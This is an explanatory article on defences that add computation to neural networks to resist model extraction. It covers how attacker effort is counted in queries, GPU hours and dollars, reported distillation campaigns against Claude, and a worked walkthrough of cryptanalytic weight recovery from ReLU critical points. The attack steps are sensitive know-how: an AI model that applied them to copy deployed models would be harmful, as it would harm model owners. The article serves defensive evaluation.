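# Raising the Cost of Model Extraction by Adding Computation to a Deployed Network: How Attacker Effort Is Defined and Measured

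## What model extraction is and where added computation comes in

Model extraction is the copying of a trained neural network by an outsider who can send it queries, has obtained its file, or can observe the hardware it runs on. Several proposed defences rest on the claim that if the owner adds layers, neurons or other operations to the network before deploying it, copying it will take more effort, while its answers will stay the same or very nearly so. *A Protection against the Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chabanne, Despiegel and Guiga, 2020) makes this claim for small extra layers that pass their input on almost unchanged. Other defences put the extra computation in the saved file, in the program that runs the network, or in front of the service that answers queries. Whether the claim holds depends a good deal on what counts as a copy and on what the attacker can see.

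Owners care about extraction mainly because copying a good network costs much less than making one. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) notes that the search for an architecture and training settings often costs more than the final training run. Training data also cost money. Some attackers instead want the copy for reconnaissance, so they can find inputs that fool it and try them on the original. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) notes that the law protects models as trade secrets, but only until the secret is out.

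Large language models are now copied on an industrial scale through distillation, which means training one model on the text another produces and does not require the other model's weights. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three AI laboratories drew over 16 million exchanges from the company's Claude models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Seven months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data harvested this way by around 90 to 99 percent.

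### A network small enough to check by hand

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a table of weights, adds a second list of numbers (the biases) and passes every result through a fixed nonlinear function. Training sets the weights and biases, which are the network's parameters. The most common nonlinear function in the extraction literature is the ReLU, max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A neuron is the part of a layer that computes one weighted sum, adds a bias and applies the ReLU.

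Take a network with a single input x and two neurons:

- first neuron = ReLU(2x − 2)
- second neuron = ReLU(x − 3)
- output = first neuron − 3 × second neuron + 1

Below x = 1, both neurons give zero and the output is 1. Between 1 and 3, only the first neuron is active, and the output is 2x − 1. Above 3, both are active and the output is −x + 8. The function is therefore piecewise linear, meaning that its graph is made of straight pieces. The three pieces meet at corners at x = 1, where the first neuron switches on, and x = 3, where the second does.

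An outsider who can only choose x and read the output can still find those corners. The slope rises by 2 at the first corner and falls by 3 at the second, and each change equals the neuron's incoming weight times its outgoing weight (2 × 1 and 1 × −3). Attacks that recover the weights of real ReLU networks start from the same kind of corners, called critical points, in input spaces with hundreds of dimensions or more.

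### Changes that leave the answers alone

The change in slope determines only the product of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. Doubling the first neuron's incoming weight and bias, so that it computes ReLU(4x − 4), and halving its outgoing weight leaves every output unchanged. So does swapping the two neurons, or adding a third with an outgoing weight of zero. Changes like these, which alter the network's structure or weights but not its outputs, are called function-preserving.

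Jagielski and colleagues show that an attacker cannot recover the exact weights of a ReLU network from its inputs and outputs, because rescaling, reordering and dead neurons allow many different networks to compute the same function. At best, the attacker can recover one of those networks.

An owner can add a whole layer in the same way. No value is negative after a ReLU, so a further layer that applies ReLU to each value again returns what it received. The two-neuron network is now one layer deeper, its file is longer and it runs a little slower, but its graph has the same three pieces and the same two corners. The extra layer makes no difference to an attacker who sees only answers. This counts against the claim that added computation protects a network, and it is why Chabanne and colleagues train their extra layers to imitate the identity plus some noise, which changes the predictions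 slightly but adds new corners.

### What the attacker can reach

An attacker with oracle access can choose the model's inputs and see its outputs, but cannot see its internals. Any customer of an online prediction service has this kind of access. The attacker usually has a limited query budget, because the service charges for queries or caps their number.

Services differ in how much each answer reveals. A classifier first computes one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax, a standard formula, then converts these scores to probabilities: logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 for "cat", "dog" and "fox" become about 66%, 24% and 10%. The service may return all of these numbers or only the winning class, "cat", which is called a hard label. An attacker learns much less from a hard label, since the logits can change a lot without changing the winning class. Some services also return explanations,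 such as a map of the image regions that most influenced the result. Oliynyk and colleagues treat these explanations as a further type of output.

An attacker with the model file has every weight and the full list of operations. An app that runs its network on the user's phone, for example, gives the user this file. The attacker can usually run the network as it is, so they already have a perfect working copy. A defence can still make the original structure and weights hard to read from the file, or hard to reuse in another program.

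A side channel is information that leaks when a model runs, such as timing, memory traffic, power consumption or electromagnetic emission. Chabanne and colleagues cite earlier work by Batina and others, who recovered the structure of networks from such measurements, and note that these attacks are a familiar threat to smartcards and other embedded devices.

Real attacks can mix these kinds of access. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) describes an attack by Coqueret and others that combines queries with an electromagnetic signal showing whether an individual ReLU is active. Laboratory experiments sometimes give the attacker more access than any outsider would have. Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) had access to the target's gradients, hidden values and even parameters in the first stage of their experiments in *Extraction meets Distillation*. They report this access separately from the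 number of labels they requested. A query count alone would greatly understate what such an attack requires.

### What counts as a copy

The target model, T, is the network under attack, and C is the attacker's copy. C is called a substitute model if the attacker trains it on T's answers. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish three attacker goals, listed here from easiest to hardest.

| Goal | Formula |
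|---|---|
| Task accuracy | maximise Pr[label of C(x) = y], over inputs x with true labels y |
| Fidelity | maximise Pr[label of C(x) = label of T(x)], over inputs x from a chosen distribution |
| Functional equivalence | C(x) = T(x) for every possible input x |

Experiments estimate these probabilities by counting answers on a test set. Suppose the target classifies 90 of 100 test images correctly. A copy that repeats all 90 correct answers and all ten mistakes has 90% accuracy and 100% fidelity. A copy that gets all 100 right has 100% accuracy but 90% fidelity. A thief who wants a working product would prefer the second copy, while someone looking for inputs that fool the original would prefer the first because it makes the same mistakes as the original.

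Accuracy is the easiest goal because the attacker can do well on it without matching the target's errors. High fidelity is harder to reach by training. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites a study in which the attacker had all the training data and settings, yet the copy agreed with the target on at most 93.4% of inputs. Fidelity also depends on which inputs the attacker cares about. Agreement on ordinary photographs is weak evidence of agreement on photographs altered to cause errors.

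Two networks are functionally equivalent if they give the same output on every input, including inputs no user would send. Jagielski and colleagues show that deciding whether two networks are equivalent is NP-hard even with access to both sets of weights, which means no efficient method is known for the general case. Experimenters therefore tend to settle for agreement on nearly all inputs, within a stated error.

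A theorem in the same paper shows how much harder functional equivalence can be to achieve than high fidelity. For any k, there are two-layer networks of width 3k that take on the order of pᵏ queries to extract with functional equivalence, where p is the number of values each input feature can take. Such a network outputs zero everywhere except on a patch covering at most one part in pᵏ of the input space, which the attacker must find by trial. For 8-bit pixels p is 256, so with k = 4 a network twelve neurons wide takes roughly 4.3 billion queries. Yet a copy that always outputs zero would agree with it on all but about one in 4.3 billion inputs drawn at random, so the construction does not hinder an attacker who only wants high fidelity on such inputs.

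### Recovering the weights and copying the behaviour

The most important distinction in judging added computation is between recovering the target's parameters, or weights, and copying its behaviour. An attacker who copies the behaviour ends up with a network that answers as the target does, but its parameters may be different. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) draws a similar distinction between extraction through a prediction service, which often aims to copy the behaviour, and cryptanalytic extraction, which aims to recover the parameters using methods from code-breaking.

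An attacker who uses queries alone can recover a network's weights only up to changes that preserve its function, such as rescaling and reordering. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) accordingly defines the aim as finding any set of parameters that gives the target's output on every input. Biswas and colleagues stress that agreement between predictions on ordinary tests does not identify a network's parameters, and a substitute model may well have a different number of layers from its target.

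The two kinds of attack also work on very different targets. According to *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, query-only weight recovery has so far required small or simple ReLU networks that calculate in high precision, typically 64-bit arithmetic. It therefore could not be used on that paper's own targets, which were larger convolutional networks running in 16-bit arithmetic. Behaviour copying has no such restriction. Oliynyk and colleagues collected 97 papers that present methods for it, 47 on image classifiers and the rest on targets that include language models, recommender systems and autonomous driving.

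A defence can make one kind of extraction harder without affecting another. Extra corners may confuse an attacker who reconstructs weights from corners, but an attacker who trains a substitute on the target's answers doesn't need to find them. Conversely, Anthropic has Claude summarise its reasoning before responding, which makes the transcripts less useful as training material but would not hinder an attacker who measures the chip's power consumption.

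Some theory suggests that depth can also make a network's behaviour hard to learn. Jagielski and colleagues cite a proof that, for deep random networks, a broad class of learning methods, including gradient descent, needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with depth. But those networks have random weights in every layer. A trained classifier with a few near-identity layers inserted computes almost the same function as before, so there is little reason to expect the result to apply to it.

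### Where the extra computation can go

Chabanne and colleagues observe that protections against side channels concern the implementation of a network, whereas a protection against oracle access has to modify the architecture itself. The place where an owner adds computation therefore goes a long way towards settling which attackers will ever encounter it. There are five such places:

- Between layers, the owner inserts a small network that receives one layer's output and hands it on nearly unchanged.
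- Within a layer, the owner adds neurons that contribute nothing to the output, or whose contributions cancel out.
- In the stored file, the owner rewrites the saved network as a longer or more tangled list of operations with the same result.
- In the execution schedule, the program that runs the network performs dummy operations or changes the order of the real ones, so that timing and power measurements no longer line up with the layers.
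- At the query interface, the service makes each client solve a computational puzzle before it answers, or varies how much of the network it runs from one query to the next.

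## How an attacker's effort is counted

Computation added in any of these five places burdens the owner, usually every time the network runs, so it is worth adding only if it burdens the attacker much more. Researchers measure the attacker's effort in queries, operations, GPU hours, days or dollars. These units do not convert easily into one another, and a defence can raise one without changing the others.

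### Queries

The number of queries is how many inputs an attacker must send to the target model to produce a copy of a given quality. The query budget is the most the attacker could send, given the service's limits, their money and the risk of getting cut off. Oliynyk and colleagues found that papers often use the two terms interchangeably, which can hide the effect of a defence. Suppose an experimenter allows 50,000 queries and the copy stops improving after 8,000. If a defence raises the 8,000 to 16,000, the attacker needs twice as many queries, but a paper that reports only the budget will give 50,000 both times. Some attackers also use queries to label a validation set for choosing among candidate copies, and Oliynyk and colleagues recommend counting those queries too.

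Some answers are more useful to an attacker than others, and a query count ignores the difference. Sha, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can't Steal?*, attacked image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers (an embedding) for other programs to use. They compared copying an encoder from its embeddings with copying a classifier built on that encoder from its hard labels. The copies agreed with the target on 78.5% of test images using embeddings and 71.2% using labels when the queries came from CIFAR-10, the collection of small photographs on which the target was trained. Agreement fell to 50.7% and 19.2% when the queries were photographs of house numbers.

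The difference can be even larger for language models, whose answers may run to several pages. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek prompted Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an operation to extract its models' normally hidden reasoning. A thousand transcripts of such reasoning are probably more useful for training than a thousand short replies.

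The count also doesn't reflect how hard the target is to copy. Ten thousand queries is a lot for a network with a thousand parameters but very few for one with a billion. Oliynyk and colleagues discuss correcting for this by dividing the number of queries by either the number of the target's parameters or the number of examples in its training set.

### Computation and time

An operation count adds up the multiplications, additions and other steps in an attack, and doesn't depend on the machine. GPU hours are the number of graphics processors used times the hours each one runs. They are easy to price, but the amount of work done in an hour varies by GPU model. Wall-clock time is how long the attacker waits.

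Attackers can often finish sooner by renting more machines. In *Can't Hide Behind the API*, Tamber, Xian and Lin (2024) trained copies of commercial text-embedding models, and their largest run took about 268 hours on one GPU. If the work divided perfectly among eight GPUs, it would take about 33.5 hours but still use 268 GPU hours. A defence that only makes the attack take longer is therefore weak against anyone who can afford more machines, unless the steps of the attack must run in sequence.

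Queries also take time. Sha and colleagues left query time out of their estimates because it is normally less than the training time, but that depends on the service. Their attack needed about 37 minutes of training. Ten thousand queries sent one after another take about 17 minutes at a tenth of a second each, and nearly three hours at one second each. A limit of 1,000 queries a day per account would stretch the collection to ten days, or to one day for an attacker with ten accounts. Anthropic describes one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

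Training a substitute model usually takes several attempts, because the attacker has to choose an architecture, a learning rate and a loss function (the measure of error that training reduces). Each attempt uses GPU hours but doesn't need new queries, because the attacker can store the target's answers and train on them again. Published figures for attacker effort tend to cover only the final run.

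The choice of loss function can greatly affect how well a copy performs, even when the number of examples stays the same. Cont-Steal, an attack devised by Sha and colleagues, pulls the copy's embedding of an image towards the target's embedding of the same image and pushes it away from the embeddings of other images. Tamber and colleagues tried this on text with 100,000 examples, and the copies averaged 21.2 or 47.1 points on six search tests, depending on one setting. A simpler loss that only matched each pair of embeddings gave 52.1 with the same number of examples. A measurement of effort therefore applies only to the attack that was tried, and a better attack may take less effort.

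### Data and labour

The attacker needs inputs to send. Oliynyk and colleagues sort these into four kinds:

- data from the same distribution as the target's training set
- data for the same problem from a different distribution
- unrelated data
- no real data at all, in which case the attacker generates artificial inputs

An attacker who lacks data can often make up for it with many more queries. Most of the attacks in the study used between 0.01 and 1 query for each example in the target's training set. The data-free attacks that used millions of queries made at least 100 per example, which is at least five million queries for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.

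Measures of an attacker's effort also rarely count the public pre-trained models an attacker starts from. Tamber and colleagues started their copies from BERT, a text model that anyone can download. They found Cohere's embedding model easier to copy than OpenAI's, and suspect this is because Cohere's model also started from a version of BERT. They did not test that explanation, but if it is right, an attacker who correctly guesses which model the target started from needs fewer queries and less training.

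Labour is the hardest item to price and can be nearly all of the cost when the attacker has the model file. In *Mind Your Weight(s)*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) examined 46,753 Android apps and found 1,468 that ran a machine-learning model on the phone. Of these, 602 (41%) left the model unencrypted. The researchers ran the other apps and searched their memory for the decrypted model, which they found in 66% of them. They needed no query budget and trained no substitute model.

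Their effort went into writing the tool, which then worked on one app after another. Many apps also shared models, so the 18 distinct models they extracted affected 347 apps. An estimate of labour should therefore separate the work needed for the first theft from the work needed for the next. If an expert needs a week to undo a defence and can then automate the process, the defence adds one week of work for attackers in total, however many models it protects.

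### How good a copy the money buys

The cost of an attack is informative only alongside the quality of the resulting copy. Tamber and colleagues provide a good example, because they trained the same kind of copy on three amounts of data. The scores below, out of 100, measure how well each model ranks its top ten search results on questions similar to the training text. The GPU cost uses their rental price of $0.74 an hour.

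| Training examples | GPU hours | GPU cost | Copy of Cohere's model | Copy of OpenAI's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 6 | $4.44 | 67.5 | 59.4 |
| 400,000 | 20 | $14.80 | 69.8 | 64.9 |
| 8.7 million | 104 | $76.96 | 71.4 | 68.6 |
| Original model | – | – | 71.1 | 71.7 |

If success means a score of 67, the smallest run is enough to extract Cohere's model, while extracting OpenAI's takes more than 400,000 examples. If success means matching the original, the full data is enough for Cohere's model but not for OpenAI's.

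The answer also depends on the test. On a wide range of subjects outside the training text, even the larger copies that took 268 GPU hours scored below the originals, averaging 47.1 against 52.8 for Cohere's model and 46.7 against 52.5 for OpenAI's. These runs therefore don't show how much effort it would take to match the originals on those subjects. An experiment that runs out of data, money or time before reaching its threshold shows only that this attack would have needed more.

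Some papers give attacker effort asymptotically instead of measuring it. They describe how effort grows with the size of the network and ignore constant factors. Suppose one attack takes 1,000 × n operations on a network of n neurons and another takes n². The second grows faster, but it takes fewer operations on any network with fewer than 1,000 neurons. An owner deciding whether to add neurons needs to know the growth rate, which a measurement at a single size cannot give. To judge whether the current network is safe, the owner needs the measured effort, because the constcontant factors matter.

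Asymptotic results also need a success threshold. Copying the twelve-neuron network from the previous section takes billions of queries if the copy must be functionally equivalent, but none if it only needs high fidelity on random inputs.

### Adding the costs together

The simplest way to combine the units is to convert them into money:

total cost = queries × price per query + GPU hours × hourly rate + data + labour

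Sha and colleagues calculated the first two terms at 2022 prices. They used Amazon's price of $1 per 1,000 queries to its image-recognition service and Google Cloud's price of $2.934 an hour for an Nvidia A100 GPU. One of their targets was an encoder trained on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, a method for learning from unlabelled images.

| | GPU hours | GPU cost | Query cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
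| Training the encoder from scratch | 20.01 | $58.68 | – | $58.68 |
| Copying it with Cont-Steal | 0.62 | $1.83 | $10.00 | $11.83 |

The $10 implies about 10,000 queries. Data and labour do not appear, and the image collections were public.

These figures give a break-even point, the number of queries at which copying stops being cheaper. If a defence multiplies the queries by k without changing the training cost, copying costs 10k + 1.83 dollars. That reaches $58.68 when k is about 5.7, or roughly 57,000 queries. If the extra answers also lengthen the training in proportion, the whole $11.83 is multiplied by k, and break-even comes earlier, at a k of about 5.0. The three other encoders that Sha and colleagues priced break even at values of k between 5.3 and 5.9 when only the queries increase.

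The quality of the $11.83 copy is less clear. Sha and colleagues write only that it performs similarly to the target on later tasks. In one of their other experiments, a copy scored 72.9% and its target 73.4%. In another, where the target carried a hidden watermark, the copy scored 76.9% and the target 86.4%. An attacker who needed to close a gap of nearly ten points would presumably have to pay more.

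In this example, a six-fold rise in queries would make theft uneconomic only because the target was so cheap to train. In *SSLGuard*, Cong, He and Zhang (2022) priced a larger encoder at $5,713.92 to train and $72.49 to copy. The total cost of copying it would have to rise about 79-fold before training became cheaper. Owners generally most want to protect their expensive models, and for those a defence that multiplies the attacker's cost by five or ten changes little.

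The comparison also assumes that the attacker could train an equivalent model instead, with the same data and know-how. The $58.68 pays for one training run with settings that already work. An attacker without a suitable dataset may prefer theft even when it costs well over the break-even point. An attacker who wants inputs that fool one particular model cannot reliably replace it by training another from scratch, so the cost of training does not limit what they would spend on theft.

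Two years later, Tamber and colleagues copied commercial models. They estimated $88 for OpenAI's embeddings or $68 for Cohere's, plus $198 for the longest training run, for a total of $286 or $266. Queries made up about 85% of the total in the 2022 example but only 26% to 31% here, so doubling their number or price would have raised each total by its query share. Cohere had also published its embeddings of the same text collection, so an attacker could have obtained much of the training data for free.

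### Copying on an industrial scale

The prices from 2022 and 2024 are historical and come from experiments by small research groups. The largest known campaigns were much larger. In February 2026, Anthropic reported 16 million exchanges, attributing over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. In June, Ofonagoro (2026), in *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, reported a further 28 million. By September, Anthropic's count for Alibaba was over 151 million. The two counts for Alibaba may cover different periods, and all these figures include only the traffic that Anthropic detected and attributed.

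The February campaigns averaged about 670 exchanges per account, so the average account would have stayed under a cap of 1,000 queries per account, even though that cap would seriously hinder a lone attacker.

These counts are hard to convert into dollars. In a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) describe how companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. With a flat fee, each extra query lowers the average price. For example, a hypothetical $200 subscription used for 20,000 exchanges costs one cent per exchange. Multiplying the number of exchanges by the list price could therefore considerably overstate what the attacker paid.

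However, a query price leaves out some of the attacker's costs. The advisory describes proxy services that get around regional restrictions, software that switches routes when a provider blocks one, and checks on whether the provider has tampered with its answers. Somebody has to build and run all this, so it belongs under labour.

The cost of building a model without copying is also uncertain. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the true cost of data that the company obtained through distillation. That omission makes the figure a poor baseline for comparison.

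Anthropic did not report how close the resulting models came to Claude, or how much of their ability came from the copied answers. The campaigns show that attackers can make millions of queries to a public service, but not how many they need to make a copy of a given quality.

### What 47 attack papers report

Oliynyk and colleagues examined 47 papers on copying image classifiers to see whether their results could be compared. Only a small minority stated a threat model, meaning what the attacker knows, can do and wants, and in some of those the experiments did not match it. For the papers that stated none, the reviewers had to infer the threat model from the experimental set-up.

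They then grouped the attacks by the attacker's knowledge. There are 24 combinations of four kinds of data, three kinds of output, and a substitute architecture that either matches the target's or differs from it. They argue that attacks can be compared fairly only within one combination. No combination has more than eleven papers, and a quarter have none.

Papers in the same group may still report different measures of success, and no measure appears in all 47. Twelve papers gave details of how they measured transferability, the share of inputs altered to fool the copy that also fool the target. The largest alteration they allowed ranged from 0.01 to 0.9. Larger alterations generally make success easier, so the scores can't be compared directly.

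The targets were also mostly easy. Forty-five of the papers used CIFAR-10 or the small greyscale images of MNIST or Fashion-MNIST. One attack that queried with random noise worked against classifiers of handwritten digits but failed against CIFAR-10 classifiers. Only seven papers reported whether the target had started from pre-trained weights, and 29 did not report it for the substitute, even though pre-training can be a considerable advantage.

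The query numbers look unrealistic for many deployed systems. Most experiments used fewer than 50,000 queries, very often between 10,000 and 50,000, and only a small fraction of the papers worked with under 1,000. Data-free attacks usually needed millions. Oliynyk and colleagues cite a survey in which outsiders could not query most deployed models at all, and some models allowed fewer than 100 or 1,000 queries. They add that a monitoring system can cut off a suspicious client after as few as 100 queries.

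This criticism is convincing for a classifier inside a company's own product, but less so for a public service with millions of customers. Unlimited queries were the second most common answer in the same survey, and the campaigns against Claude got past restrictions by spreading traffic over thousands of accounts. A realistic query budget depends on the service, so a paper should specify the kind of service it covers.

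These numbers are hard to compare across papers, which matters more for testing a defence than how large they are. If one paper reports an attack on an undefended network using the target's own training images, and another reports an attack on a defended network using unrelated images, the difference in queries could come entirely from the images. To isolate the effect of the defence, the experimenter has to keep the data, outputs, starting weights and success threshold the same.

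### The attacker's factor and the owner's factor

An owner who is considering added computation needs two ratios:

- a = attacker's total cost with the defence ÷ attacker's total cost without it, for a copy of the same quality
- d = cost of answering one query with the defence ÷ cost of answering it without

The defence is promising only if a is well above d. If a defence doubled the queries needed for the $11.83 theft and made each answer 10% more expensive to compute, the attacker would pay $21.83, so a would be about 1.85 and d would be 1.1. That ratio is favourable but not enough, because theft would still cost far less than the $58.68 for training.

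If the added computation leaves every answer unchanged, someone training a substitute needs the same 10,000 queries as before, and a is exactly 1. If the owner passes the 10% on to customers, the query bill rises to $11 and the total to $12.83, which makes a about 1.08, still below d. Passing on the cost can never push a above d, because the attacker's GPU bill stays the same. Every honest customer also pays the higher price. The calculation changes if a service makes clients solve a computational puzzle before each answer, because they then spend computation as well as money.

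The ratios also don't account for volume, since the attacker pays once for each copy while the owner pays on every customer query. If a service answers 100 million queries a month at a computing cost of $0.0005 each, a 10% overhead costs the owner $5,000 a month. In the example where the defence doubles the number of queries, it adds $10 to the attacker's bill.

A defence also has a separate value of a for each attacker goal. If the defence adds corners to a ReLU network, for example, a might be 2 for recovering the weights and 1 for copying the behaviour, so a single multiplier for "extraction" could refer to either.

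## How queries reveal the weights of a ReLU network

Extra corners are meant to slow an attack that works out a network's weights from the corners it already has. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) presented the most precise version of this attack at the time. Chabanne and colleagues proposed their extra layers in response to it and three related attacks.

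The approach comes from code-breaking, with the network's weights in place of a cipher's key. A cryptanalyst who can run a cipher without knowing its key may feed it pairs of slightly different messages and deduce the key from how the outputs differ.

Carlini and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the number of layers in the network and their widths, can send any numbers as input, and sees the raw output. They also assume that the network returns a single number, calculates in 64-bit arithmetic, and uses ReLU throughout. They treat only the ReLU assumption as fundamental and leave relaxing the others to later work.

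### A network with two inputs and two neurons

The whole attack fits on a small example:

f(x₁, x₂) = 3·ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 1) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

A is the first neuron and B is the second. A critical point of a neuron is an input at which the neuron's value before the ReLU is zero, and all of a neuron's critical points form its critical hyperplane. With two inputs, each hyperplane is a line, given by 2x₁ + x₂ = 1 for A and x₁ = x₂ for B. The attacker knows that there are two neurons but doesn't know any of the network's weights or biases.

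### Searching along a line

The attacker picks a line through the input space and looks for places where the slope of the output changes. For example, on the line x₂ = 0, with x₁ running from −1 to 1.5, the slope is 0 at the left end and 7 at the right end, so at least one neuron must switch between them.

Repeatedly halving the interval would find a corner, but it takes about one query per binary digit of precision. Carlini and colleagues use a quicker method. They extend the straight pieces from both ends of the interval to the point where the pieces meet, and query the target there. In the example, the pieces meet at x₁ = 3/7, where they predict an output of 0. The target returns 3/7, so there must be more than one corner. The attacker splits the interval at 0.25, where the slope is 1, and repeats the method on each half. This time the pieces meet at x₁ = 0 and x₁ = 0.5, and the target's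 outputs match both predictions.

That took nine queries, two for each of three slopes and one for each of three checks. The attacker now has the critical points (0, 0) and (0.5, 0) but does not know which neuron each belongs to. The check can give a wrong result if several corners happen to cancel out, but Carlini and colleagues did not observe this in practice.

In a larger network, the attacker repeats the search on many random lines. If every neuron were equally likely to turn up, finding each of N neurons at least twice would take well over N log N critical points (N log N is about 250 for a network with 60 neurons). Some neurons almost never switch, and a limited search will miss them. Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, point out that missing such a neuron does little harm, because it behaves almost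 linearly and the next layer of the copy can absorb it.

### From slopes to a signature

The next step is to measure the gradient, which is the list of slopes in each input direction, on both sides of a critical point. Around (0.5, 0) the measurements are:

- at (0.6, 0), where A and B are both active, the gradient is (7, 2)
- at (0.4, 0), where only B is active, the gradient is (1, −1)

The difference is (6, 3). B contributes (1, −1) on both sides, so it cancels, leaving A's incoming weights (2, 1) multiplied by its outgoing weight, 3. This product is enough to show that A's incoming weights are in the ratio 2:1.

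The attacker can find the bias from the critical point, where the neuron's value is zero. If the weights are (1, 0.5), the value at (0.5, 0) is 0.5 plus the bias, so the bias is −0.5. The attacker now has x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 0.5, which is half of A's true expression. A neuron's weights and bias, known up to a common factor, are called its signature.

Measuring a gradient over n inputs takes n + 1 queries, one at a starting point and one a small step away along each input. Measuring it on both sides takes 2(n + 1) queries, which is 6 in the example and 1,570 for a 784-pixel image. *Beyond Scalar Probes* (Abad, Carlet and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,570 queries per neuron with this method and 6,268 with a version of the 2020 procedure. The only computation is some subtraction and division.

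The 2020 implementation steps outwards from the critical point along one input at a time. This preserves precision but loses the relative signs of the weights. For B, whose weights are 1 and −1, it would measure a slope change of 1 along each input. The attacker therefore also steps along both inputs at once. The slope change would be 2 if B's weights had the same sign, but it is 0, so they have opposite signs.

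If the target returns several numbers, each provides a separate measurement of the same weight ratios. Abad and colleagues combined these measurements, which reduced the error in a neuron's weight direction about 18-fold on trained networks in 32-bit arithmetic, with no extra queries.

### Steps that are too long or too short

This works only if a single neuron switches between the two measurements. Neurons A and B both switch at (1/3, 1/3), where their hyperplanes cross. An attacker who compared the region where both are active with the region where neither is would find a difference of (7, 2), whose ratio of 3.5:1 matches neither neuron's weights.

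Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction*, give the exact condition for such a mix-up in the first layer. If the attacker steps a distance ε either way from a critical point x in direction δ, a second neuron with weights w also switches when

|value of the second neuron before its ReLU at x| < ε × |w · δ|

At (0.5, 0), B's value is 0.5 and its weight on x₁ is 1, so any step along x₁ shorter than 0.5 stays on the same side of B's hyperplane. A short enough step always exists unless the two hyperplanes cross at the critical point.

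Kurian and Aysu (2025), in *Train to Defend*, tried to exploit this requirement by training the neurons in a layer to have similar weights, so that they would switch together. Their worked example uses two neurons with identical weights, which doesn't hinder the attacker. The mixed measurement has the same ratio as either neuron alone, and the attacker can replace the pair with one neuron. Neurons with similar but not identical weights could hinder the attacker. Wu and colleagues measured how often a probe makes more than one neuron switch in networks trained by Kurian and Aysu's method. In the widest network, with 64 neurons per hidden layer, 10,385 of 301,632 probes (3.4%) crossed more than one first-layer hyperplane at a step size of 0.001, but none did at 0.0001.

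Very short steps can also make the measured slope inaccurate, because it is a small difference in output divided by a small distance. If each output may be wrong by η, the slope may be wrong by 2η divided by the step length. For an output near 1 and a step of 0.0001, rounding the output can cause an error in the slope of about 2 × 10⁻¹² in 64-bit arithmetic, 0.001 in 32-bit and nearly 10 in 16-bit.

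Abad and colleagues measured the effect on networks with 784 inputs and one hidden layer of 8 or 32 neurons, trained to recognise handwritten digits. They used their version of the 2020 procedure and gave it the critical points. For each attempt, they scaled each neuron's weights to length 1 and took the largest error in any weight or the bias. The error below is the median of these values over many attempts.

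| Arithmetic | Usable crossings | Error in the signature |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 99% | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 32-bit | 97% | 0.0041 |
| 16-bit | 1.1% | 0.22 |

In 16-bit arithmetic, few crossings were usable, and even on those the typical recovered weight vector pointed about 48 degrees away from the true one. A network that runs at low precision for speed therefore already resists this form of the attack without added layers.

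The attacker also needs detailed outputs. Probabilities are detailed enough, according to Canales-Martínez and colleagues, because the softmax is smooth and leaves the corners visible. Carlini and colleagues say that adding noise or returning only a label would easily break their attack. However, later attacks work from labels alone, including one in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026).

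### Sorting the observations by neuron

A random line crosses hyperplanes from every layer, and the attacker can't tell from a single critical point which layer or neuron it came from. The attacker therefore computes a signature for every point as if it belonged to the first layer, then looks for signatures that repeat. First-layer hyperplanes are flat, so all points on the same hyperplane give the same signature.

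Hyperplanes from deeper layers bend. Suppose the example had a second layer with a neuron ReLU(a + b − 1), where a and b are the outputs of A and B. Where A and B are both active, this neuron's boundary is the line x₁ = 2/3. Where only B is active, the boundary is x₁ − x₂ = 1. The two segments meet on A's hyperplane, at (2/3, −1/3), and give different signatures, (1, 0) and (1, −1). In a network with many neurons, most signatures from deeper layers appear to match no others, and the attacker sets them aside for later.

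At the second layer, inactive neurons in the first layer also hide some of the weights from the attacker. On the stretch where only B is active, a is zero, so the slopes contain no information about the new neuron's weight on a. On average, about half the neurons in a layer are inactive at any given input, so each observation covers only part of a signature.

The attacker fills the gaps by combining observations. If one gives the weights (2, 1, ?, 4) and another gives (4, 2, 3, ?), halving the second makes the first two entries match, and the full signature is (2, 1, 1.5, 4). If no single factor makes the shared entries match, the observations came from different neurons.

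Rounding errors make the matches approximate. Wu and colleagues report that the original attack accepts a pair once enough entries agree after scaling, and that ten matching entries are enough for a neuron with 784 inputs. The attack then merges all observations connected by a chain of such pairs, so one false match can join the observations of two neurons. Kurian and Aysu's defence caused this kind of error, and Wu and colleagues defeated the defence by comparing all the shared weights and the biases.

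Sorting takes no queries because the attacker only compares pairs of observations, about 31,000 pairs for 250 critical points. The attacker must query the target again only if some weights are still missing.

### What stays unknown, and which part of it matters

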